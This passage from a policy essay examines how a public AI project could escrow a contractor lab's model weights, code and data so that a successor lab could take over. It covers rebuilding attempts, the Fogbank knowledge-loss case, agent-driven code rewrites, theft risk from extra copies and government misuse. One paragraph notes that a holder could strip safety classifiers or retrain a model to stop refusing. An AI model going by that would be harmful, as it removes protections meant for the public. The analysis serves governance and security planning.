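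10²⁶ ÷ (90 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 32,000

Keeping a model running is the easy part. Cloud companies routinely host open-weight models they didn't train, so a successor with the weights, tokenizer and inference code should be able to do the same within weeks. It would also have to maintain the surrounding software. *When Your AI Provider Goes Bankrupt*, a blog post by the security company NetSPI, warns that the libraries and drivers around an abandoned model stop getting security fixes.

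### What outsiders have managed to rebuild

The best evidence on the harder tasks comes from people who tried to rebuild published models, usually without the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe. Some less famous models are exceptions, and *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists several projects that publish data and code as well as weights, including the Allen Institute's OLMo.

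In 2024, the chipmaker AMD used the code and data from the Allen Institute's OLMo to train its own model with about a billion parameters. In its announcement of AMD OLMo, the company reported that its model averaged 48.8% on a set of reasoning tests, compared with 49.3% for the Allen Institute's latest model of that size, and that AMD's model used less than half as much computation. So another company can take over a complete pipeline and get a very similar result.

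But the Allen Institute had prepared its files for outsiders, while a frontier lab writes code for colleagues who can ask each other questions. The institute had also already trained OLMo on similar AMD chips. AMD's run needed only about 10²² operations, one ten-thousandth as many as the frontier run in the table.

DeepSeek-R1 is a better guide to what happens when important files are missing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of this reasoning model and a paper on its training, but not the training code or data. According to the paper, DeepSeek also applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-32B, which then scored 47% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.

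*DAPO* (2025), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes an attempt to repeat that result from the same starting model. Their first serious attempt reached only 30%, and they suspected that DeepSeek's paper had left out critical details. They eventually reached 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek, by making several small changes to the method. For example, they skipped problems that the model always or never solved, because it learned nothing from them, and changed how the grader treated answers that exceeded the length limit.

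These results came out in March, two months after DeepSeek's paper. A strong team can therefore work out missing details fairly quickly, at least when each experiment is small and the team has a published score to aim for. A successor training a new frontier model would have no such score.

The weights can also make up for some missing data. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started the Open R1 project to rebuild DeepSeek's pipeline. DeepSeek had trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, on R1's answers but hadn't published those answers. The Open R1 team used R1 to generate new ones and trained a similar model on 350,000 of them. It scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's version, and 89.0% on an easier mathematics test, against 93.5%. A successor could use a deposited model in the same way to replace lost examples, but it wouldn't learn from this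 how to train a model better than the one it was copying.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much developers know that others don't. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, separating the effects of computing power, release date and developer. At the frontier, computing power explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others.

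This is encouraging for a successor with plenty of chips. But the researchers also found that one company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold. They couldn't say how much of the difference came from experiments, specialisation or something else, so even a lab's own engineers may not know exactly why one run went better than another. The data also end before much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning, where private tasks and graders probably matter more.

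### How the United States forgot how to make Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by American submarines. The government had made it in the 1980s, and nobody disputed its right to make more, but when it began refurbishing the warheads in 2000, it no longer knew how to make the material.

GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the National Nuclear Security Administration had kept few records of the manufacturing process and that almost all the experts had retired or left. The old factory was gone except for a small pilot plant. The agency decided it needed two years to relearn the process and planned to open a new factory in March 2005. The factory started about a year late, which halved the time for practice.

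In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches. A crash programme called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million:

| What the money paid for | Cost |
|---|---|
| Solving the production problems | $22 million |
| Developing an alternative material | $23 million |
| Keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited | $24 million |

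Lost knowledge explains only part of this. The agency had planned to practise at the pilot plant, but moved the money to other weapons. In 2000 it also considered a material that was easier to make, but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the auditors described terrible management rather than a lack of expertise. The agency said that retirements had made the work harder, but that it had solved the problems and the new material was at least as good as the old.

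The technical fault is the most useful part of the Fogbank story for AI. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* draws on an article in a Los Alamos journal, which describes engineers rebuilding the process from historical records because most of the original staff were unavailable. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* reports that the same article traced the fault to an impurity. The old process had left this essential impurity in the material, and the modern process removed it. The original workers hadn't known that it mattered, so even good records might not have mentioned it.

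A training pipeline could easily contain something similar. Suppose a program for removing duplicate web pages has a bug that leaves extra copies of good textbooks in the data. A careful successor would fix the bug and get a worse model. With a complete deposit, the successor could at least run the old program and compare the results, whereas the Fogbank engineers no longer had the old factory. This is a good reason to make the successor reproduce a small model exactly as the old lab trained it before changing anything.

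Delay would also be more expensive for an AI project. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour to rent, 32,000 of them cost about $1.5 million a day. Leaving them idle for 45 days would cost as much as the Fogbank overrun.

### Chips, licences and people

A successor needs the right kind of chips as well as enough of them. Labs rewrite the most heavily used parts of their code for particular hardware, and some train on chips that few other companies have in large numbers. Code for Google's own chips, for instance, would need changes to run on an NVIDIA cluster.

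The AI company Together and its partners had this problem in 2023, when they followed the published description of Meta's LLaMA to train the RedPajama-INCITE models on Summit, a US government supercomputer. *RedPajama* (2024) reports that current versions of PyTorch, the standard software for training models, didn't support Summit's IBM processors, so the team had to build its own version. Summit's older NVIDIA chips also lacked the number format used in most modern training. The larger model scored about four points lower than the comparable LLaMA model on a broad set of tests. The researchers thought the number format was partly responsible, though they also had to guess at parts of Meta's data.

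A run on 32,000 chips also depends on software that assigns the work, detects broken machines, and restarts from the last checkpoint. Much of this software is specific to one data centre. The project should have the successor run the old lab's code on its own cluster several months before the handover, while there is still time to ask the lab why it fails.

The successor would need to buy its own licences for commercial text and software. The Computer & Internet Lawyer points out that it may also need permission to show the old lab's source code to the companies that maintain the third-party parts. A lab may use its other commercial models to write training examples or grade answers. The deposit wouldn't normally include those models, so the project should either license them or require the lab to use graders it can hand over.

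The simplest way to get knowledge that isn't in the files is to hire the people who have it. The same article suggests this when a software supplier fails, because its programmers may be out of work. Hiring is much harder after a planned replacement, because the old lab is still in business and can pay its best engineers to stay.

The project's contract can require the old lab to give its successor some help. The US government has a standard clause for services that must continue without interruption, FAR 52.237-3, which can require the outgoing contractor to train its replacement for up to 90 days after the contract ends. The contractor must also let the successor interview its staff and must release those who agree to move. For an AI project, it seems sensible to have a longer overlap and to make part of the old lab's final payment depend on whether the new team can complete a training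 run, since the old lab could otherwise attend every meeting but explain very little.

### Would AI agents make the handover easy?

AI agents can now read a large codebase, document it and rewrite it in another language. If a successor can give the old lab's code to a few hundred agents and get clear instructions back the next day, missing documentation is a much smaller problem than it was for Fogbank. Two large rewrites in 2026 give this argument some support.

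Bun, which Anthropic owns, is a widely used program for running JavaScript. According to Bun (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work of moving about 535,000 lines of code from the Zig language to Rust. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, notes that the rewrite took 11 days in May and cost $165,000 in model fees, but it still had no stable release by 27 July. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, lists a series of missed dates up to 17 August and more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting for a decision.

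The new version worked well enough for serious use. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found it in Anthropic's own coding tool in July, running on a very large number of computers. The translation was quick, but finishing the product took much longer.

GitHub used agents to move the software behind its Copilot assistant from TypeScript to Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size, over 800,000 lines, wasn't affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, sets out to separate the reality from headlines that credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes a gradual replacement over about 14.5 weeks, in 128 reviewed steps, while GitHub kept releasing new versions.

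Both teams had advantages that a successor would lack. They were rewriting their own software, so someone who knew the product would often notice an agent's mistake. They could compare the new program with the old one, which was still running. They also had large sets of automated tests, which show within minutes or hours whether a change has broken something.

A mistake in training code may not raise an error. The run continues and the model turns out slightly worse, perhaps only after billions of tokens, as Gensyn found with its low-precision calculation. If an agent suggests 20 possible causes for a drop in quality, and each takes a month to test on the same 1,000 chips, testing them all would take 20 months, however quickly the agent wrote the code. Smaller experiments would rule out many of the causes, but the successor would still need people who can judge which of those experiments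 to trust.

Agents should help most with tasks that have a clear right answer, such as moving code to a different chip, finding calls to the old lab's servers, or checking that a data program still gives the same output. They can also compare thousands of run logs and ask the old lab's engineers about anything the code doesn't explain. The project should start this work at least a year before it changes labs, because afterward the engineers will be less helpful or gone.

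Agents could also make the original problem worse. Piirainen reports that in one month Bun's automated contributor made 15,800 changes to the code and Sumner made 790. If a contractor lab works this way, its pipeline may have parts that no employee fully understands, and interviewing the staff won't help much. The lab should therefore deposit the instructions it gave its agents and the records of their work, which may be the only explanation of why the code was written the way it was.

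### How quickly a deposit ages

Even a deposit that the successor understands perfectly becomes less useful as other labs find better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability, then related each model's capability, *C*, to the computation used to train it, *F*:

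*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures how good the methods are. They estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed for a fixed result therefore falls each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

If the successor uses methods that are *m* months old, it needs 6^(*m*/12) times as much computation as a lab with current methods. The sixfold annual rate is very uncertain, mainly because the researchers could estimate *k* from only three families of Llama models. Two of the families implied rates of 4 and 20, and the researchers' full range runs from 1 to 50. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters.

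| Age of the methods | Extra computation at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year | At 50 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 7.1 times |
| 12 months | 3 times | 6 times | 50 times |

Other estimates vary just as widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the required computation halved every 8.4 months from 2012 to 2023, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a yearly factor of 2 to 6, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that most of the progress has helped large training runs more than small ones, so a frontier project would probably lose more by using old methods than a university would.

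At the sixfold rate, a successor using six-month-old methods would need about 78,000 chips to do what a current lab could do with 32,000. A rival frontier lab would use its own methods and take whatever was still useful from the deposit, so the age of the deposited methods matters most to a public body with no other training pipeline.

The weights lose value in a different way. The old lab has already done the training, so they work as well after a year as on the day of the deposit, but they become cheaper to replace. If a model cost $600 million to train, another lab using newer methods could train an equally good one a year later for about $100 million, and eventually someone will publish one for free.

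Downloadable models can quickly catch up with escrowed weights that aren't updated. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best downloadable models with the best public closed ones on 3 December 2026. The leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. So if a government had received the best closed model's weights before September and no update since, it could have downloaded something about as good by December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, so for a government that won't use Chinese models, the escrowed weights would stay ahead for nearly six months.

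A single score may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer one for hacking ability. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, where developers can't train for the questions. Raschka also points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

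If the contractor lab is level with the best public models, its deposited weights are worth more than a free download only until open-weight models catch up, which takes about three months on Raschka's figures. If deposits are quarterly, the escrowed copy could be nearly worthless as a general model just before each update.

A project that is far ahead has more time before freely downloadable models catch up. At the sixfold rate, the training runs in MacAskill's plan, which are three to ten times larger, would put the project 7 to 15 months ahead of other labs, and its weights would remain better than a free download for about 10 to 18 months. The case for custody is strongest for this kind of project, which also has the fewest companies that could replace its contractor.

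Even an old deposit contains things nobody can download, such as the project's own graders, safety tests and run logs. The old training code stays useful to a public body with no training pipeline of its own until someone publishes a better complete pipeline. That should take longer than publishing better weights, because few developers publish their data and code. After six months, a rival lab with its own methods may want little more than the graders and logs.

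### Keeping the copy current

More frequent deposits would shorten only part of the delay, because the successor also has to get the files and learn how to use them. The next table assumes that releasing an escrow deposit takes a week and that the successor then needs three months before it can start a serious training run, or one month if the new engineers have already worked with the code on the project's own cluster. Three months may be optimistic, since the Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude with finished models.

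| Arrangement | Oldest the methods could be when training restarts | Extra computation at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit every three months | About 6 months | 2.5 times |
| Deposit every month | About 4 months | 1.9 times |
| Deposit every week | 3½ months | 1.7 times |
| Continuous copy held by the project | 3 months | 1.6 times |
| Development on the project's own systems | 1 month | 1.2 times |

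Moving from quarterly to monthly deposits greatly shortens the delay before a successor can carry on. Moving from weekly deposits to a continuous copy hardly shortens it, because by then most of the delay comes from people learning the system.

One advantage of periodic deposits is that the lab and the project can agree on a finished set of files and test it. They suit a project that mainly wants insurance against bankruptcy, or one whose contractor refuses closer access. But the lab can still deposit a tidy package that differs from what its engineers use.

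Continuous mirroring removes that gap. Each time an engineer changes the code or a training run saves a checkpoint, a program copies the new files to the project's storage. Code is small enough to copy within seconds. A full checkpoint takes a few hours over a ten-gigabit connection, so daily copies are practical but hourly ones are not. A petabyte of raw data takes more than nine days, so mirroring should begin when data collection does.

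The mirror must also keep old versions. Otherwise, if an engineer deleted a dataset by mistake, or a lab that had just lost the competition deleted one on purpose, the program would delete the project's copy too.

The lab's more serious objection would be that a full mirror would give the project the code behind its commercial products, since its engineers probably use the same code for those products and the project's model. If the lab filters out the commercial parts, it may also remove something the model needs, and the project may not find out until it tries to train from the copy. A separate codebase would solve this, but the lab would then have to make many improvements twice.

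Under the most thorough arrangement, the contractor works in a code repository and on a cluster that the project controls. If a training program depends on something on the contractor's own servers, it fails on the first day, and the contractor has to bring that part in or replace it. The project keeps the logs, the records of failed experiments and the discussions of each code change. Engineers from a possible successor could also work there on a small part of the model, such as its evaluations, and learn the system before they might have to run it.

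The US government already runs its nuclear weapons laboratories in a similar way, owning the sites and hiring companies to operate them. When Triad National Security took over Los Alamos from another contractor in November 2018, the computers, files and most of the staff stayed. Staff would be harder to keep on an AI project, because the AI lab's best engineers work across all its products and may own shares in it. The government could ask for a dedicated team and offer its members jobs under the next contractor, although some would refuse.

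It would also be expensive. A cluster of 32,000 accelerators would probably cost well over $1 billion to buy, though the project could rent one in its own name. The lab would be unable to use some of its internal tools and might hold back its best methods. These drawbacks are easier to justify for a project that expects to train several generations of models than for one that wants to improve a single model.

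Fogbank was made under this same system of government-owned sites and hired operators, and the government's ownership didn't preserve the knowledge of how to make it. The factory closed, the experts retired, and nobody practised the process for years. The public project would need some of its own engineers to train models on the cluster regularly, even small ones, so that the contractor was never alone in knowing how.

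## Whether a second copy creates more risk than it removes

The arrangements that would help a successor most would also help a thief. A continuous mirror puts an up-to-date copy of the model, and the code for making the next one, on a second set of machines run by a second group of staff. Someone who can't get into the lab can try to get into the mirror instead, and one success is enough because nobody can recall stolen weights.

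RAND (2024), an American research organisation, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both leaks came from copies held outside the developer, since Meta had given its weights to approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to an early customer. Neither copy was in a guarded government building, so the cases show the risk of sharing weights but are a poor guide to how often a secure site would lose them.

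### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and defined five security levels for model weights.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls and records of who used them |
| 2 | Professional criminals making a moderate effort | All copies on a small number of monitored servers |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and disloyal employees | Few people with access, through software that makes copying hard |
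| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

In 2024 RAND thought level 5 was currently impossible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The levels are a rough guide, because the experts largely agreed about the two lowest but not about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best-equipped states.

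RAND also warns that a developer with otherwise comprehensive security can lose its weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. If a lab at level 4 sends its weights to an escrow agent at level 2, a competent criminal group gains a realistic target.

### Is a government site safer than the lab?

Supporters of government custody reply that the lab may be the weaker site. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* report of 4 December on RAND assessments that put both companies at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had no access to its internal systems. But Anthropic said in its own August risk report that its safeguards didn't cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard.

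*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, reports that an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than taking its weights, but an escrow agent or cloud host would be another outside partner through which a group could gain access.

The best government sites have some protections that AI labs lack. Level 5 includes security equivalent to what the US requires for its most sensitive secrets. A nuclear weapons laboratory should already have that security for part of its work, but an ordinary ministry probably wouldn't.

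Officials can't assume that a classified network would keep weights safe. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports that in June an anonymous US official described an authorised test in which the model found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official added that this didn't mean the model could exploit them that quickly. Senator Mark Warner had made a stronger claim, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and attributing this to the head of the National Security Agency. But the test didn't compare government systems with a lab's, so it doesn't show which is safer.

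Forethought says that government involvement could improve security compared with private development, but that an international project would involve more actors than a purely American one, which could make security harder. The draft treaty defines a secure model as one that nobody can steal even with a state-level cyberattack. This standard is at least as demanding as RAND's level 5, and the project would have to meet it with nine governments involved.

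Even an excellent government site can't make the lab's copy safer. The second copy reduces the risk of theft only if it replaces the first, as it might if the contractor did all its work on a cluster the project controlled and kept nothing elsewhere. A lab that sells the same model commercially wouldn't agree to that. The government could instead help the lab protect its copy without holding the weights itself, for example by vetting employees or testing the lab's defences.

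### How exposed each arrangement is

A cold archive is an encrypted copy on drives with no network connection. Someone who stole the drives would still need the key. A live mirror has to receive new files all the time, and if it also runs the model, the weights must be readable in the chips' memory.

Companies can also copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September 2026, American security agencies accused China-based companies of doing this systematically with US frontier models. A second copy kept in a cold archive does not add to this risk, because it produces no answers to train on.

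If the copies have yearly theft risks of *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the risks are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

The next table compares the arrangements using invented figures. It assumes a yearly risk of 5% at the lab and 0.1% for an archive that stays shut, plus another 0.1% each time someone opens the archive.

| Extra copy | Yearly risk at the extra site | Chance of a theft from any site |
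|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% |
| Cold archive, never opened | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| Archive opened four times a year | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Archive opened every week | 5.2% | 9.9% |
| Live mirror, guarded better than the lab | 2% | 6.9% |
| Live mirror, guarded as well as the lab | 5% | 9.8% |
| Working copies in nine countries | 2% each | 21% |

On these assumptions, an archive that staff open every week is about as risky as a live mirror. Nine working copies are much worse, even though each is better guarded than the lab's own copy. In reality the risks aren't independent, because several sites may run the same faulty software, and a determined thief will look for the weakest site. Threshold custody avoids most of the extra risk while the files stay sealed, since a thief would need an encrypted copy and key shares from six countries.

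A second copy is worth keeping if its value exceeds the expected damage from the theft risk it adds. Suppose the project has a 10% chance each year of needing to replace its lab, and having no copy would then cost it $2 billion. The copy is then worth $200 million a year. An archive opened four times a year adds about half a percentage point to the risk of theft, so it is worth keeping unless a theft would cause more than about $42 billion in damage. For nine working copies, the limit is only about $1.3 billion. The damage might well stay under $42 billion if the stolen model mainly helped a rival company, but could far exceed it if the model helped someone start a pandemic.

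A deposited copy becomes less useful as it ages, but also less dangerous, because its weights are hardly worth stealing once open-weight models have caught up with it. A live mirror doesn't become safer in this way, because it always has the newest version.

### Testing a deposit without leaving it open

An archive needs occasional testing because one that nobody opens may turn out to be useless, but daily use by engineers would largely defeat its purpose. Some tests need much less of the deposit than others, so the choice of test matters.

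| Test | What someone has to decrypt | Roughly how long it stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the sealed file | Nothing | Not at all |
| Serve the model | Weights, tokenizer and inference code | A day |
| Resume training for a short segment | Full checkpoint, training code and some data | Three days |
| Train a small model from raw data | Training code, data and recipe, but not the frontier weights | Several days |
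| Have an independent team improve the model | Weights, code and graders | A month or more |

Hashing the sealed file shows only that it hasn't changed, so the project can test whether the model runs before sealing a deposit. The lab copies the files to a cluster in its own building that is isolated from its ordinary network, and the project's staff try to run the model there. If they succeed, they encrypt those same files, record the hash and send the encrypted files to the archive. The agent can then use the hash to confirm that the archive still holds the version that passed.

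With this method, the project could accept a new deposit every month without opening any of them at the archive. It would test the full training pipeline perhaps twice a year and run the small-model test more often, because that test doesn't use the frontier weights. Since the deposits stay sealed, the project still wouldn't know whether the archive's own staff could open and run one, but the staff could practise on an open-weight model of similar size.

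Custody conflicts with one of RAND's strictest measures. Level 5 rules out any alternative way to recover an encryption key, so that an attacker has no spare key to look for. An escrow deposit is meant to give someone other than the lab access. The project can guard that access well, but it can't follow this rule fully and still have a usable deposit.

### The methods are harder to guard than the weights

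Stolen training methods could help a thief build every later model, whereas stolen weights provide only one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to these methods. According to the paper, a lab can confine weights to a few servers, but its methods are also in documents, conversations and people's heads. The experts consulted for the paper thought that even weak attackers had a good chance of learning secrets through people. So a second group of engineers who understand the pipeline may be a bigger risk than the drives that hold the second copy.

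The main defence is compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the part they need. Under the researchers' scheme, level 3 has formal compartments, level 4 separates them with encryption, and level 5 bars anyone from working across the most sensitive compartments. A full deposit instead collects the code, data recipe, graders and run logs in one place so that a stranger can understand how they fit together.

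The project can reduce the problem by encrypting each part with its own key. An engineer checking the graders wouldn't need the pretraining code, and someone testing whether the model starts wouldn't need the graders or the pretraining code. But a successor eventually needs people who can see the whole system, and the researchers acknowledge that separating staff is particularly hard in AI research. A sensible compromise is to let engineers from a possible successor each learn one part beforehand, and to join the parts only once the project has decided to change labs. The handover would be slower than if one team had already learned everything.

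### Who inspects the custodian?

A custodian can promise level 4 security and deliver level 2. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, examined seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that a regime works less well if it lacks a capable body in charge, clear requirements, penalties or ways to check compliance.

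They compared four ways to apply this to AI labs:

| Approach | Likely security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|
| Standards the government enforces by law | High | High |
| Security as a condition of selling to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Low | Low |

Only the first is meant to hold off state hackers. It would include in-person inspections, government attempts to break in, and quarterly risk reports. The researchers worry that strict conditions would discourage companies from selling to the government. A public project has more bargaining power because it offers one very large contract, and it could write the same inspections into that contract without waiting for a new law.

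The contract could bind a private escrow agent in the same way. But a government that holds the copy would be inspecting itself, and officials may hesitate to report that their own ministry has failed. The project could ask the legislature's auditors, or inspectors from another member country, to inspect the site instead. The site should pass before the first deposit arrives, since finding a problem afterwards may be too late.

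### If the holder misuses the model

Good security doesn't prevent misuse by a holder that is entitled to open the files. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was a customer that wanted to drop the lab's usage limits. A government with the full deposit and its own engineers could drop them without asking, and could also remove the safety classifiers or train the model to stop refusing requests.

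Forethought's note lists concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of a government project compared with regulated private companies. A government that wanted to search every citizen's messages for criticism of its leaders would once have needed thousands of officials, any of whom might refuse or tell a journalist. With its own copy of a frontier model, it might need a data centre and a few dozen staff. If a lab hosted the model instead, the lab might notice and object, although it can't see what happens on a classified network, and some labs wouldn't object anyway.

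Others think it is worse to let companies decide. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that Anthropic alone decided not to release Mythos Preview widely, and that no regulator could have stopped a wide release. The article argues that elected governments should license the largest training runs and be able to pause a release. This is a strong argument for giving governments power over what labs do, but a weaker one for giving them the weights, because a regulator can stop a release without having a copy. It also applies better to decisions a legislature makes in public than to those officials make in secret.

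If a government holds a copy, the law or contract should list its permitted uses, such as testing the deposit, keeping the service running and supplying a successor. Any other use would need new approval. Several people should have to agree before anyone opens the files, which RAND already recommends at level 3 to protect against theft. To prevent misuse as well, those people must come from separate institutions, because three officials who report to the same minister are little better than one. The project might choose one of its own staff, one person from the legislature's audit office and one from another member country.

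Each use of the copy should leave a record that the holder can't edit, with a duplicate sent directly to an outside auditor. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes further checks for an American government project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to block new training runs. A separate team would monitor risks, so that the people managing those risks didn't assess their own work. Staff could raise concerns anonymously through a representative, and the process would have to reach a decision. The project would also plan how to respond if the weights were stolen or insiders tried to seize power.

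These checks should work well against a rogue official or an overeager department. They would be much less reliable against a head of government willing to ignore the board and replace the auditors. Misuse of a cold archive would be easier to notice, because someone has to break a seal and assemble the keys, which several people would see. Misuse of a live copy already running on government machines might go undetected for much longer.

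### Who is responsible for a released copy?

Suppose a successor receives the weights and trains them further, and a criminal then uses the new version to attack a hospital network. The lab that built the model, the successor that changed it, and the public project that ordered the handover could each plausibly blame the others.

AI safety laws are mostly written for companies that both develop and control a model. Just Security describes the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general-purpose models, and that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place on frontier developers. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally counts as the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. If a successor spent a month and 10²⁴ operations improving a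 model trained with 10²⁶, it would be far below the limit of about 3.3 × 10²⁵. The successor might then avoid a provider's full duties for the new version, and the old lab could hardly carry them out for a model it can't inspect.

American law may protect a contractor from some claims for damages. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter, the Supreme Court set three conditions for this protection when a design is faulty. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the contractor must have warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about. A lab would have difficulty writing precise specifications, because nobody can describe in advance everything a model should do. It could meet the third condition much more easily by including a frank list of known hazards with each deposit.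 It is also unclear how far courts would extend the rule to a civilian AI project.

The contract should therefore name who is responsible for each copy from the moment of release. The successor could take over monitoring, safety tests and incident reports for its version, and the project could agree to pay claims against the old lab over copies it no longer controls. The lab should remain liable for dangers it knew about and hid. It should also have to tell the successor about any serious flaw it later discovers in the same family of models, since it may be the only company still studying them. A private escrow agent would have to insure against theft for far more than its usual liability cap.

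If the weights leak, people will want to know whose copy it was. The lab can make this easier to establish by putting a slightly different hidden mark in each holder's copy. But the mark changes the hash, so a marked deposit would not match the model on the live servers. The agent should first compare the unmarked weights with the live model, then watch the lab add the mark and record a new hash for the archived copy.
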